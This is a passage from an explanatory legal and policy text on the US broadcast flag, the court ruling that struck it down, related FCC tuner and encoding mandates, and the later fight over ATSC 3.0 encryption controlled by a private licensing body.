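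The FCC approved TiVoGuard without distance limits. It said it aimed to prevent "indiscriminate" redistribution, while the MPAA wanted to prevent all "unauthorized" redistribution. Maya could send a film to her laptop without the studio's permission, but not to thousands of strangers. The limit of ten devices on one account also kept her laptop from passing the film to Tom's recorder, and his recorder from passing it to someone else's. The agency called the fears about local and regional television speculative.

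The studios continued to contest the approval, and TiVo filed a defence. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, also supported the FCC's narrow goal and described TiVoGuard and SmartRight as "an important proving ground" for it (CDT, 2004).

The decision left viewers with more freedom than the studios had first proposed. The MPAA's original plan relied on DTCP and would have blocked all transmission of flagged programmes over internet-type networks, according to TV Technology's *FCC Approves Broadcast Flag*. But TiVo still had to ask a federal agency for permission to use its own technology for flagged programmes, and its competitors and the studios could object before any customer tried it. A smaller company might not have had the money for lawyers or been able to wait for a decision.

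### Objections and the FCC's answers

The FCC allowed people who already owned digital receivers that ignored the flag to keep and resell them. It argued that there were still too few of these receivers to stop studios from supplying valuable programmes, but that this would change as sales grew.

Software radios were harder to fit into the rules. With a suitable radio receiver, an ordinary computer running a program such as GNU Radio can do the work of a demodulator. GNU Radio is open source, so anyone can change its code. If it checked for the flag, a programmer could delete the check and publish the new version, which an ordinary user could install in minutes. Open-source software therefore seems unable to meet the robustness test unless users lose the freedom to modify it.

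The EFF asked the FCC to exempt software demodulators. The FCC said that its rules had to cover computers with tuners because exempting them would make the system useless. It added that the ordinary-user test gave the manufacturers of these computers flexibility. It left open how to treat purely software demodulators and asked for more comments. EFF's *FNPRM Comments* (2004) addressed this question, but the FCC had not settled it when it approved the thirteen technologies.

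Libraries worried about teaching and archiving, and the American Foundation for the Blind about people who need to adapt equipment or programmes. The FCC answered that the flag did not change copyright law, and that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act already had exceptions for libraries and some reverse engineering. It also promised to approve technologies in a way that encouraged accessible formats. This answer deals with people's legal rights better than with their practical problems, because a teacher who is entitled to use a clip may still have no device that will send it to her students.

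Adelstein's dissent gave everyday examples: a parent might want to email relatives a local news clip of a child receiving an award, or a teacher might use the internet to show a class a rebroadcast of a space shuttle launch. He and Copps also objected that stations could flag programmes that were no longer in copyright or never had been. Copps pointed out that these could include broadcasts of government meetings. The majority did not want to judge which programmes deserved protection, and it accepted the stations' argument that local news has commercial value too. That concern is reasonable for news, but a rule against flagging public domain works would have required the regulator to judge a programme's copyright status rather than its value.

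Both commissioners also wanted the FCC to commit to checking whether a technology collected information about what people watched. The FCC left privacy off its list of factors but could still consider it under a general heading.

Critics said the extra technology would make televisions more expensive. The FCC called the cost "de minimis", meaning too small to matter, because many products would contain the same protection for pay television anyway. The licence fees suggest this was true for large companies. DTCP cost manufacturers between $10,000 and $18,000 a year, plus 5 to 7 cents for each device certificate. If every device needs one certificate, the fees come to at most about 11 cents per television for a company that makes 500,000 a year, but at least $20 per receiver for a company that makes 500 specialised receivers a year. A small manufacturer could have avoided the fees by leaving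 out digital outputs, but its product would have been less useful.

The most serious objection was that a single unprotected copy of a film could be enough to defeat the flag. Somebody could make that copy with an older receiver, a home-made demodulator or the analogue output that the FCC had left open on every new device. Once it was on a file-sharing network, other people could download it without bypassing any control. The FCC replied that cable and satellite television had the same analogue problem, and that the industry was working on it.

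The FCC also argued that an imperfect control was still worth requiring. It did not believe that "individual acts of circumvention necessarily undermine the value or integrity" of a whole system. It gave the example of DVDs. Software to break their encryption was already available on the internet, yet studios had earned a record $11.6 billion from protected DVDs in 2002, more than they earned in cinemas. The FCC concluded that the encryption was "an adequate 'speed bump' for most consumers" and that the flag would work in the same way.

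The DVD figures show that studios will keep using a format after its protection fails, which was relevant because the FCC mainly wanted to keep them supplying free television. They do not show that the encryption caused the sales, since people might have bought just as many discs without it. A speed bump also works better against some kinds of copying than others. It can greatly reduce the number of people who copy a disc for a friend, because each of them has to defeat the control, whereas on a file-sharing network only the first person has to. The flag would probably have stopped most viewers from uploading programmes, but it would have done much less to stop them from downloading those that someone else had uploaded.

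The FCC could have tested its prediction by tracking which programmes studios offered to free television before and after the mandate. Adelstein pointed out that the order included no way to evaluate whether the flag was achieving its goal, and that the agency would need evidence of this if studios later asked for stronger controls.

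## Why the court struck down the broadcast flag

The broadcast flag rules never took effect because the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, struck them down on 6 May 2005, eight weeks before manufacturers had to comply. The court held in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2005) that Congress had never given the FCC the power to write the rules.

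Five library associations and four groups representing consumers and internet users brought the case, and the MPAA joined it to defend the rules. The challengers argued that the FCC lacked the power to require the flag, that the rules conflicted with copyright law, and that the agency had not reasoned properly. The court agreed that the FCC lacked the power and did not decide the other two arguments.

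### Whether the libraries could sue

A federal court can decide a case only if the person who brings it has standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the other side's conduct causes and that a ruling could remedy. An association can rely on an injury to just one of its members. The libraries thought their standing was obvious and said little about it. The FCC didn't contest it, but the MPAA questioned it in one paragraph of its brief.

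When the judges heard the case in February 2005, they were unsure whether the libraries had standing to sue. On 15 March the D.C. Circuit issued a first ruling, under the same case name, that asked the libraries for more evidence. The court wanted to know whether any member stored broadcasts and sent copies to distant places, and exactly how the flag would hinder this. It also asked about online teaching that copyright law permits, and about any other injuries apart from higher prices. The libraries had two weeks to submit sworn statements showing a "substantial probability" of harm to at least one member.

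Judge Sentelle dissented and would have dismissed the case. He thought the libraries had not shown standing and that his two colleagues were giving them a "road map" for creating it. If one colleague had agreed with him, manufacturers would probably have had to comply with the flag rules that July.

The American Library Association's *Supplemental Brief of Petitioners* (2005) came with 13 sworn statements. A librarian at North Carolina State University described helping a professor put short clips of a Spanish-language talk show on a password-protected website for distance-learning students. Vanderbilt University's archive held more than 40,000 hours of television news. It sent recordings of one cable network over the internet to 140 subscribing libraries and hoped to make similar arrangements with broadcasters.

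Others described commercial or personal losses. Jack Kelliher of Utah had sold more than 3,000 digital tuner cards in a year for computers that run open-source software, and said redesigning the card for the flag would almost double his production costs. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Stanford, posted clips from news programmes on his blog to criticise them. Wendy Seltzer, then a lawyer at the EFF, said she could no longer repair her parents' home-made video recorder remotely from another state if the flag took effect.

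Some of the statements probably exaggerated the harm. Vanderbilt expected to have to replace recording equipment in studios that had cost over $100,000, but the FCC had let people keep their existing receivers. The archive was also still recording analogue broadcasts, which the flag did not restrict, although the archive would have needed digital receivers once those broadcasts ended. In its reply, the FCC disputed some of the libraries' claims about how much the rules would prevent.

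The court needed only one example of harm, and it chose the Spanish course. The FCC did not dispute that the clips were lawful. The MPAA argued that manufacturers might one day get approval for a device that could send such clips, so any harm would be the manufacturers' fault for not offering one. The court called this argument "specious". The university could already send the clips but probably could not under the rules, and a ruling against the FCC would prevent that harm.

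### The FCC's claim over television receivers

Judge Edwards, who would also write the car stereo ruling fifteen years later, began from the principle that a federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it. Some supporters of the flag had pointed to a section of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 on licences for digital television. Opponents replied that this section covered only the stations and the quality of their signals, and the FCC did not rely on it. The FCC had cited many sections of law in its order, but it defended the rules only under its ancillary jurisdiction.

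Ancillary jurisdiction has two conditions. A rule's subject must fall within Title I of the Communications Act of 1934, which covers interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio. The rule must also be "reasonably ancillary" to the FCC's duties, meaning it must help the agency do something Congress has told it to do.

The Supreme Court developed this test in three cases about cable television, when no statute expressly told the FCC to regulate cable. In 1968 the Court allowed some regulation because cable systems carried signals by wire and the FCC needed to regulate them to carry out its duties over broadcasting. In 1972 it narrowly upheld a rule that made larger cable systems offer programmes of their own. Chief Justice Burger cast the deciding vote, but thought the FCC's position strained the outer limits of its power. In 1979 the Court struck down a rule that made cable systems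 open channels to outsiders, because Congress had forbidden the FCC to impose that kind of requirement on broadcasters.

Those cases mainly concerned the second condition, since a cable system plainly communicates by wire. The flag case turned on the first. The FCC's argument went as follows:

1. Title I covers all interstate communication by wire or radio.
2. Congress defined communication to include the equipment used to receive it, as well as the transmission itself.
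3. A digital television is equipment for receiving broadcasts, so Title I covers it even when it is not receiving one.
4. The flag would help the FCC to promote varied programmes and the switch to digital television, so the rules were ancillary to its duties.

Edwards rejected the third step. The definition covers apparatus "incidental to" a transmission, and he read this to mean apparatus that is taking part in one. At most, therefore, Title I lets the FCC regulate a receiver while it is receiving.

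Suppose Maya's television receives a film and she later sends her recording to a laptop. By then the station's transmission has ended, so the television is no longer taking part in it. The flag concerned only this later stage. Stations could broadcast the film and televisions could receive it equally well without the flag. Edwards concluded that the rules were "ancillary to nothing".

The distinction between receiving a broadcast and using it later is less clear when a television is in use. The flag rules could restrict the digital output Maya was using to watch a film while the station was still broadcasting the rest of the film. The ruling seems to assume that the transmission of each part of a programme ends as soon as the television receives it. This is a reasonable way to separate reception from later use, but Edwards did not explain it.

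Edwards's argument about the consequences is stronger. If Title I covered receiving equipment at all times, the first condition would exclude very little. Philips had warned the FCC that this view would give the agency complete authority over consumer electronics and computers. Edwards compared the FCC's claim to a 1972 case about the Sears Tower in Chicago. Residents feared that the skyscraper would cause ghost images on their televisions and asked the FCC to intervene. The FCC said it had no power to do so, and another appeals court agreed, because the building was not engaged in communication even though it affected it.

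### The evidence from later statutes

The FCC had never before claimed ancillary power over what receivers do after a transmission ends, and it admitted that it was using its power over manufacturers in a new way. Edwards also found two later statutes that would have made little sense if the agency had always had this power.

The first was the All-Channel Receiver Act of 1962. Many televisions could not receive the newer UHF channels, so Congress gave the FCC the power to require sets that could. An early version of the bill also let the FCC set minimum performance standards for all televisions, but Congress removed that wording after critics objected. In 1980 the D.C. Circuit held that the Act did not let the FCC demand better UHF reception than existing technology could provide. Edwards reasoned that if the FCC had no general power over how well televisions receive programmes, it could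 hardly have general power over what they do with those programmes afterwards.

The second statute, from 1982, let the FCC require household electronics to withstand radio interference. The members of Congress who settled its final text wrote in their report that this authority was "now necessary", which suggests that the agency did not already have it. The FCC replied that the statute's main purpose was to stop states and cities from making their own rules. Edwards noted that the members raised that subject only several paragraphs later.

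On their own, the later statutes would be modest evidence. Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and members of Congress in 1962 or 1982 could not know for certain what their predecessors meant in 1934. Edwards used the later statutes only to confirm a conclusion he had already reached from the 1934 Act.

The FCC also asked the court to defer to the agency's reading of its own powers. Under a 1984 Supreme Court decision, *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Edwards answered that deference applied only where Congress had given the agency authority over the subject, which was the point in dispute.

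In 2003, FCC commissioner Kathleen Abernathy voted for the flag but wrote that she had doubts about the agency's jurisdiction and hoped any court reviewing the rules would do so before they took effect.

The court did not decide whether the flag would work, whether it was worth its cost, or whether it left enough room for fair use. It also placed no limit on what Congress could require, so Congress could have reversed the ruling's practical effect by giving the FCC the missing power. After the ruling, stations could still put the flag in their signals, but manufacturers did not have to respond to it.

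### The digital tuner mandate

The FCC had won an earlier case about televisions because a statute authorized its order. In August 2002, it ordered manufacturers to put a digital tuner in every television with a screen of 13 inches or more, and in other devices that received broadcasts, such as some video recorders. It began with the largest sets, whose buyers would notice the extra cost least.

| Deadline | Devices that needed a digital tuner |
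|---|---|
| 1 July 2004 | Half of televisions of 36 inches or more |
| 1 July 2005 | All televisions of 36 inches or more, and half of those between 25 and 36 inches |
| 1 July 2006 | All televisions between 25 and 36 inches |
| 1 July 2007 | All televisions between 13 and 24 inches, and other devices that received broadcasts |

Few people were buying digital tuners because there was little to watch on them, and broadcasters had little reason to make digital programmes for so few viewers. Americans bought about 200,000 digital tuners in 2001, when 105 million households watched television. Congress wanted analogue broadcasting to stop by the end of 2006, but stations in a local market could get an extension if 15% or more of its households could not receive digital programmes.

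The Consumer Electronics Association, the manufacturers' trade group, challenged the order and lost. The D.C. Circuit decided *Consumer Electronics Association v. Federal Communications Commission* on 28 October 2003, a week before the FCC adopted the flag. Judge John Roberts, now Chief Justice of the United States, wrote the opinion.

The FCC relied on the All-Channel Receiver Act, which lets it require televisions to be capable of "adequately receiving all frequencies" that it allocates to television. The association argued that Congress was thinking only of UHF in 1962. It conceded that the words appeared to cover digital broadcasts too, but complained that the FCC was reading them literally. Roberts replied that this was "not the most damning criticism when it comes to statutory interpretation", and that Congress could have written a law about UHF alone but chose broader words.

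The association also objected that many of the roughly 85% of households with cable or satellite television would pay for a tuner they never used. Roberts answered that a power to require tuners necessarily includes a power to make some people buy features they don't want. Larger production would also lower the price for everyone, and cable subscribers could avoid the cost by buying a monitor with no broadcast tuner, which the rules did not cover.

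Estimates of that cost varied widely. Companies and trade groups put the initial figure at $169 to $250 a set. For 2007, consultants for the broadcasters predicted $16 and three manufacturers predicted $50 to $75. The association didn't expect its own figure of $200 to fall in the foreseeable future. The FCC accepted the manufacturers' range. Roberts thought the FCC's analysis was "hardly a model of thorough consideration", but good enough given how uncertain any forecast was.

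The tuner and flag mandates both required manufacturers to add something to televisions, but a tuner operates during reception, and Congress had expressly given the FCC power over what televisions can receive. The tuner mandate was also easier to enforce. Viewers had no reason to disable a digital tuner, even if they didn't need it, so the FCC did not need robustness rules.

### Encoding rules for cable and satellite

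The limits on the FCC's power can also hurt device owners. In 2002 cable companies and electronics manufacturers negotiated standards for televisions that customers could plug into a cable system without a separate box. Their agreement included encoding rules that barred television providers from switching off a connector on a customer's equipment during a particular programme or deliberately lowering the picture quality of broadcast programmes. The rules also limited copy protection according to the type of programme.

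The cable companies would accept these limits only if their satellite competitors had to follow them too. The satellite companies, which had not taken part in the negotiations, objected, but the FCC adopted the rules for both industries in 2003. EchoStar, later called DISH Network, challenged the rules in court, and the D.C. Circuit struck them down in *EchoStar Satellite L.L.C. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2013).

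This time the FCC could cite two specific statutes. In section 629 of the Communications Act, Congress told it to ensure that customers could buy equipment such as cable boxes from independent shops and manufacturers. In section 624A, Congress told it to make cable systems work properly with televisions and video recorders. The FCC argued that the agreement would help achieve both aims and would collapse without encoding rules for satellite.

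Nobody disputed the first condition for ancillary jurisdiction, because cable and satellite companies were plainly engaged in communication. The FCC did not meet the second. Judge Brown pointed out that shops already sold satellite equipment, so the agency did not need encoding rules to create that market. Section 624A mentioned only cable systems, although Congress knew how to include satellite. In 2010, the FCC had also weakened its claim that the rules were essential by partly waiving the ban on switching off connectors at the MPAA's request.

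Brown was especially wary of letting a private agreement expand an agency's power. If the FCC could impose a rule on satellite companies because cable companies insisted on it, she asked, could the cable companies also have demanded a limit on the number of high-definition satellite channels? Her concern applies to many technical mandates, because agencies and legislators often start from a deal between the industries involved. Such a deal can be evidence that a requirement is practical, but it does not give an agency authority over companies that did not sign it.

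Judge Edwards agreed with the result but wanted a narrower ruling. He thought section 629 might allow encoding rules for satellite companies in other circumstances, and that the FCC had lost because it had not explained the connection. Public Knowledge, one of the groups that had challenged the broadcast flag, also criticised the court's reading. It argued that Congress wanted standard equipment that worked nationwide, and that having satellite boxes in shops did not achieve this.

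The ruling affected cable customers too. The FCC had insisted that its orders could not work without the encoding rules, so the court cancelled the orders completely, including the criteria for televisions that manufacturers labelled "digital cable ready".

### Deference after *Loper Bright*

In both the tuner case and *EchoStar*, the judges used *Chevron* to assess at least part of the FCC's argument. Brown doubted whether courts should have to defer to an agency about the limits of its own power, and noted that the Supreme Court was about to consider the question. In May 2013, the Supreme Court held in *City of Arlington v. FCC* that courts should defer. For the next eleven years, an agency with general authority under a statute could expect some deference even when it was unclear how far that authority went.

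The Supreme Court abandoned this approach in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about whether fishing companies had to pay for government observers on their boats. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that judges must use their own judgment in interpreting statutes. They may find an agency's view persuasive, particularly if the agency has held it for a long time or it draws on technical expertise. But they can no longer accept an agency's reading merely because the statute is unclear and the reading is reasonable.

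Suppose a statute lets an agency set standards for the "performance" of radio equipment, and the agency orders manufacturers to include a circuit that records where each radio has been. A judge applying *Chevron* might have found "performance" unclear and the agency's reading just reasonable enough to uphold. Under *Loper Bright*, the judge must decide whether "performance" actually includes keeping such a record, and strike down the rule if it does not.

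Congress can still deliberately give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to choose a technical standard. A court then decides how far that discretion extends and whether the agency used it reasonably. Courts also give agencies considerable leeway on factual and policy judgments, such as the FCC's forecast of tuner prices. The Supreme Court said that *Loper Bright* did not by itself undo earlier rulings that had relied on *Chevron*.

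The three FCC cases would probably have the same results today. The agency received no deference in the flag case and some in *EchoStar*, and it lost both. Roberts upheld the tuner mandate under *Chevron*, but he also thought the plain words of the 1962 Act supported it. *Loper Bright* matters more for new mandates based on old or vague statutes. For example, an agency that tried to require a function in AI chips under existing export-control law would have to persuade a court that its reading of that law was the best one.

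### Attempts to restore the flag

Supporters of the flag vowed to ask Congress for the missing power, according to *Broadcast Flag Burning*, a comment on the ruling from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The analog hole bill of December 2005 was part of the same campaign for technical controls but dealt mainly with analogue video. In 2006 members of Congress introduced bills on flags for digital television and radio.

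Senator Ted Stevens included a broadcast flag for television in S. 2686, a large communications bill. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, named Senator Gordon Smith as another supporter. The bill would have authorised the FCC to bring back its 2003 rules with several changes, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Protection of Digital Television*. Viewers could have sent short excerpts over the internet and whole programmes over a home network. Schools and universities could have used programmes in distance-learning courses, as copyright law already allowed.

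The changes addressed some objections to the original flag. The North Carolina professor could have kept posting clips for the Spanish course, and a parent could have emailed relatives a short piece of local news. The bill would also have allowed longer extracts from news and public affairs programmes whose commercial value lay mainly in being timely, but it let the broadcaster decide which programmes qualified. A station that wanted to restrict its news could have claimed that the recordings would remain valuable for years.

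A Senate committee put a revised version into H.R. 5252, a bill that the House had already passed without a television flag. It would have banned stations from using the flag to restrict timely news and let the FCC review their decisions after complaints. It also stated that the bill did not affect fair use. For distance learning, it would only have required the FCC to start approving suitable technologies within 30 days, so teachers might have had to wait for a device that could use them.

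The television flag did not restrict the number of copies, but a flag for digital radio could have limited how often Maya copied a song or stopped her from recording it at all. Record companies feared that people would use new radio receivers to build music collections without buying anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Protection of Digital Audio Radio Broadcasts* (2007) explains that the record companies wanted satellite radio companies either to pay higher royalties or to accept controls on recording.

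Two bills would have given the FCC power over radio. H.R. 4861 would have let the agency regulate the licensing of all technologies needed to send and receive digital radio, and would have required any rules to ban unauthorised copying as well as redistribution. S. 2686 mentioned only "indiscriminate redistribution" and would have set up a board of industry and public interest representatives to draft a rule consistent with fair use. Opponents argued that a radio flag would end the freedom to record music at home that Congress had protected in the Audio Home Recording Act.

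Congress passed none of these bills. It moved the end of analogue broadcasting to February 2009 and later to June, when full-power stations completed the switch without a flag mandate. The switch undermines the claim that digital television needed the flag to succeed. It is weaker evidence on whether studios kept particular programmes off free television, because studios had many other reasons to sell programmes to cable channels.

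The cancelled rules stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another six years. In August 2011 the FCC (2011) announced that it was removing 83 outdated rules, including the fairness doctrine, which had required broadcasters to present opposing views. The deletion of the flag rules took effect on 9 September, when the agency published *Broadcast Applications and Proceedings; Fairness Doctrine and Digital Broadcast Television Redistribution Control* (2011). It did not ask for public comments, because the rules already had no legal effect.

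## Control by private licence in the new television standard

The 2005 ruling stopped the FCC from deciding what a television must do with a marked programme, but broadcasters could still encrypt their programmes and control who received the keys. Major American networks and station owners now do this on ATSC 3.0, a newer transmission standard marketed as NextGen TV.

A manufacturer has to sign a licence to get keys for its receivers, and the licence can have its own compliance and robustness rules. A manufacturer that broke the encryption instead would risk liability under the 1998 ban on circumvention tools. Because the law protects the encryption, whoever controls the keys can set requirements for televisions without Congress mandating any function.

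### Who issues the keys and certificates

In 2017, the FCC let stations adopt ATSC 3.0 voluntarily. Older televisions cannot receive it, so most stations that switch must also keep broadcasting their main channel in the existing standard, ATSC 1.0, by sharing transmitters with another local station. The FCC's *Fifth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) put sales of ATSC 3.0 receivers at about 14 million, compared with 125 million television households in the country.

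A private body, the ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA), runs the security system. Its founders were ABC, CBS, Fox, NBCUniversal, Univision and Pearl TV (a group of large station owners). It uses Google's Widevine for encryption, and stations need licences from both A3SA and Widevine.

A3SA also administers signal signing, in which a station adds a cryptographic signature to its signal so that receivers can check who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. TV Tech's *Security, Content Protection High Priorities for NextGen TV* explains that without signatures, an attacker between the transmitter and the receiver could change what appears on the screen.

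Stations buy their signing certificates from a company called Eonti, which charges $998 a year for the signal and $499 for interactive applications. A3SA charges another $1,000 to $2,000 a year for encryption, depending on the size of the market. A small station that bought all three would pay $2,497 a year. The trade group for low-power stations told the FCC that signing costs could put many of its members out of business. This seems exaggerated for a single station, but the fees would add up for a company that owned dozens of tiny ones.

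The certificates also give A3SA power over stations that don't encrypt. At a future date A3SA calls "high noon", receivers will either stop showing unsigned signals or display an error message. Weigel Broadcasting, a station owner, simulated this with a test laboratory and found that the receivers did not show unsigned programmes, even unencrypted ones. Weigel said that A3SA was the only practical source of certificates for television and could revoke a station's certificate for breaking its terms. Websites, by contrast, can buy certificates from more than a hundred authorities.

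Receiver manufacturers must sign A3SA's licence, follow its design rules and pass its tests. These tests are separate from those for the NEXTGEN TV logo, which certifies that a device can receive and display ATSC 3.0 signals. The testing company Resillion's guide *How to get NEXTGEN certified* (2023) lists the two approvals separately. A shopper could therefore buy a box with the logo that cannot show the encrypted channels.

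Consumer groups complain that the licence terms are confidential. The published rules for a competing encryption system suggest how strict such terms can be. Microsoft's *Developing SL3000 Products* requires protections to withstand professional software tools, and secret keys to be difficult to extract even with professional hardware tools. The broadcast flag rules, by comparison, required protections to withstand only ordinary users.

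### Receivers that could not show encrypted channels

The best-known case is the HDHomeRun, a box made by a small company, SiliconDust. It connects to an aerial and sends programmes over a home network to the owner's televisions, phones and computers. It was the first ATSC 3.0 receiver box on the market, in October 2020, and was still Amazon's best seller in 2025. It cannot decrypt protected channels. Thousands of people, many of them HDHomeRun owners, complained to the FCC about encryption. One owner, who had helped fund the box on Kickstarter, said his investment "became worthless" when the major networks in Sacramento began encrypting.

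Pearl TV told the FCC that the box lacked the necessary level of Widevine licence and used a chip from a subsidiary of Huawei, which the American government considers a security threat. SiliconDust replied that these were "invented rules" that appeared seven months after several of its player devices had passed NextGen TV certification. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right because the licence terms are confidential.

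Other boxes can decrypt but are unreliable. Lon Seidman, a technology reviewer who campaigns against the encryption, described several problems on his blog, Lon.TV, including in *Broadcasters To Encrypt Emergency Messages with DRM*. The ZapperBox needed an internet connection to decrypt. After a few months offline, an ADTH box would not show encrypted channels until he reconnected it. A newer ADTH model failed during a blizzard even though it was online. One reviewer's tests cannot show how common these faults are, but KSAT, a Texas station whose owner supports ATSC 3.0, also warned viewers that the available converter boxes "don't seem to be reliable".

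A3SA commissioned an accounting firm to review the new televisions on sale, and reported in April 2026 that nearly 40 models could decrypt programmes with or without the internet. These models made up the "vast majority" of the 18.5 million A3SA-enabled televisions sold, according to TV Tech's *A3SA* (2026). People who want to keep an older television or watch on several screens are therefore the most likely to have trouble. Pearl TV has promoted a converter box for $60 or less. Lon.TV's *ATSC 3.0 Update* (2026) objected that the box was expected only to tune channels, at three times the price of existing tuners that also record.

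A3SA has also approved specifications for recorders and home-network boxes. These specifications allow streaming to devices such as Android, Fire and Roku, according to TV Tech's *A3SA Releases Specification Aimed at Enabling ATSC 3.0 DVR Development*. SiliconDust said in late 2026 that it still had no approved way for a box like the HDHomeRun to work offline with ordinary apps.

Encryption can block emergency alerts too, because stations embed them in the protected stream. Before a national alert test on 17 November 2026, SiliconDust asked stations to switch encryption off. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) objected that SiliconDust's concerns were inflated (Jacobson, 2026, *SiliconDust EAS Request? ‘Unnecessary and Counterproductive,’ Says NAB*). Three services dropped encryption for the test, but SiliconDust said most did not (Radio & Television Business Report, 2026, *Silicondust*).

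A3SA had already blamed alert problems on how two devices handled the encryption, as *A3SA Disputes Weigel Assertions that NextGen TV Threatens EAS* (Winslow, 2026) reported in June. This defence is only partial, because A3SA decides which designs may decrypt. A box that needs the internet may also fail in a storm, when its owner most needs the alert.

### The FCC proceeding on tuners and encryption

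In February 2025, NAB asked the FCC to end ATSC 1.0 broadcasts by full-power stations in the 55 largest markets in February 2028 and elsewhere in February 2030. It also asked the agency to require an ATSC 3.0 tuner in every new television, under the 1962 statute that had supported the digital tuner mandate. NAB argued that manufacturers were waiting for demand, viewers were waiting for better programmes, and stations could not offer those programmes while they had to broadcast in both standards.

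The manufacturers' trade group, now called the Consumer Technology Association, replied that the market was working and that a mandate should not come before consumers showed interest. It surveyed six 55-inch televisions and found that sets with the new tuner cost $80 more on average. Six sets are too few to show how much of that difference the tuner caused, and mass production might reduce it.

In October 2025, the FCC proposed letting stations choose when to stop broadcasting in ATSC 1.0. It made no firm proposal on tuners or encryption but asked for comments on both.

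A coalition including Public Knowledge, Consumer Reports and the EFF argued that encrypted channels might not legally be "broadcasting", which the Communications Act defines as transmissions intended for the public to receive. The FCC had earlier listed signs that a service is not broadcasting, such as encryption that makes it unusable without a decoder, or a private contract with the viewer. NAB replied that encrypted ATSC 3.0 channels fully met the definition. Its position is supported by the fact that viewers sign no contract and can buy a suitable television in a shop. The coalition's argument is stronger for people whose receivers A3SA has not approved.

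Broadcasters and studios defended encryption as protection against piracy. A3SA's managing director, Joe St. Jean, warned that without it valuable programmes would move to subscription services, much as studios had warned before the FCC adopted the broadcast flag. The studios' trade group also supported encryption in January 2026, according to TV Tech's *MPA Backs ATSC 3.0 Content Security Protections in FCC Comments*. Encryption can do little against piracy now, because stations must generally send the same main programmes unencrypted in ATSC 1.0. Someone copying a football match can record that version, though perhaps with a poorer picture. Encryption would matter much more once ATSC 1.0 broadcasts ended.

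Viewers could lose the most when stations end their ATSC 1.0 broadcasts. A3SA's encoding rules let people make unlimited copies, keep them indefinitely, skip advertisements and use analogue outputs, but only for programmes that a station also broadcasts in ATSC 1.0. A station must let a viewer keep a series she records today. Once it ends its ATSC 1.0 broadcast, A3SA's rules would no longer stop it from making her recordings expire after a week. NAB said it would not object if the FCC adopted its own encoding rules. The FCC asked whether it had the power to do so, since it had lost the *EchoStar* case over similar rules for satellite companies. It would probably have a stronger claim to that power over broadcasters, because it licenses their stations.

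ATSC 3.0 receivers also raise privacy concerns because they can send data back over the internet. The privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that asked for rules like those for cable and satellite companies. Seidman monitored an ADTH box and found that it contacted a Google marketing service when he tuned to an encrypted channel and the interactive features loaded. He could not see what the data contained.

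Members of Congress urged the FCC in March 2026 to complete the transition. In August, Kurz (2026), in *Will FreeCast Announcement Muddy the ATSC 3.0 R&O Waters?*, wrote that the final order was expected before the end of the year. But on 2 December, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the agency was not "all in" on ATSC 3.0. It was also considering a rival technology called 5G broadcast, an auction of broadcasters' frequencies, and doing nothing. Tayloe and Daneman (2026), in *Carr*, reported that he expected the question of those frequencies to come before the agency in 2027. So in early December 2026, the FCC required neither ATSC 3.0 tuners nor any limit on encryption.

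### Whether the flag's defeat kept controls out of television

Opponents of the broadcast flag can fairly say that the 2005 ruling protected ATSC 1.0, although it did not keep controls out of television permanently. More than twenty years later, a company can still build an ATSC 1.0 receiver without asking a studio or broadcaster for keys, and a viewer can record any programme broadcast in that standard.

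In 2003, the FCC rejected encryption largely because people who already owned digital receivers would have needed new equipment. Viewers need new equipment for ATSC 3.0 anyway, so broadcasters could encrypt the new signal without affecting how existing televisions receive the older one.

If the broadcast flag had taken effect, it might have satisfied the studios and been kept in the new standard. But the studios had wanted stricter robustness rules and distance limits than the FCC would accept, so they might well have pressed for encryption too. If they had got it, the flag's defeat would have made little difference to ATSC 3.0. The defeat clearly shifted control of the terms from the FCC to A3SA. The FCC had promised viewers unlimited copying under the flag, whereas A3SA's similar promise lasts only until the ATSC 1.0 broadcasts end.

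### Mandates and licences compared

The FCC had to publish the flag rules, answer objections and defend its authority in court. A3SA has no such duties to the public. It says that it applies its policies "equally and objectively" to all manufacturers of a given type of device, but this does not help SiliconDust if the rules for its type are the problem. TiVo could answer the studios' objections before a public agency, and it won. SiliconDust has also complained to the FCC, but no FCC rule would let the agency order A3SA to approve the HDHomeRun.

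Exemptions are also less secure under a licence. Congress wrote the exemptions for professional recorders into statute, and only Congress can remove them. A3SA chose its own encoding rules, none of which deals specifically with teachers or archives.

Licences are much easier to revise than statutes. A3SA could approve new specifications for recorders without a vote in Congress or a public comment period, while the statutory requirement for analogue video recorders is still in force although the machines are no longer made. This speed helps consumers when A3SA adds a platform they use. It also makes investment riskier for manufacturers, because the rules may change between the design of a product and its sale.

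Stations can also turn encryption on or off quickly. Seidman found that two stations in Hartford, Connecticut, had turned it off while their owners kept it on elsewhere. They could presumably turn it back on just as easily, so viewers there cannot be sure that an unapproved box will keep working.

A mandate applies to every manufacturer and importer of a covered device, while a licence binds only the companies that sign it. A company that refuses can still lose customers without any regulator having to act, because an ATSC 3.0 receiver without keys is legal but cannot show encrypted programmes. Under the broadcast flag rule, a television that illegally ignored the flag would still have shown every programme. The pressure to sign depends on how many stations encrypt. If only a few did, a manufacturer could reasonably ignore them.

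A tuner mandate could remove even that choice, depending on what "adequately receiving" means in the 1962 statute. If it means only picking up the signal, a manufacturer could comply with a set that cannot show encrypted channels. If it means showing the programme, the law would require every television manufacturer to accept A3SA's terms, and the FCC would need to control those terms to prevent A3SA, a private body, from deciding who may sell televisions.

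## Blocking functions required in scanners, televisions, routers and 3D printers

A private licence can control a device only if the manufacturer needs something from the licensor, such as the keys to an encrypted channel. Makers of radio scanners and 3D printers don't need anything like this, so governments that wanted to stop people from overhearing phone calls or printing guns had to require blocking functions by law. Congress and the FCC have also required blocking functions in televisions, for parents to use, and in Wi-Fi routers, to protect weather radar.

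### Radio scanners and cellular calls

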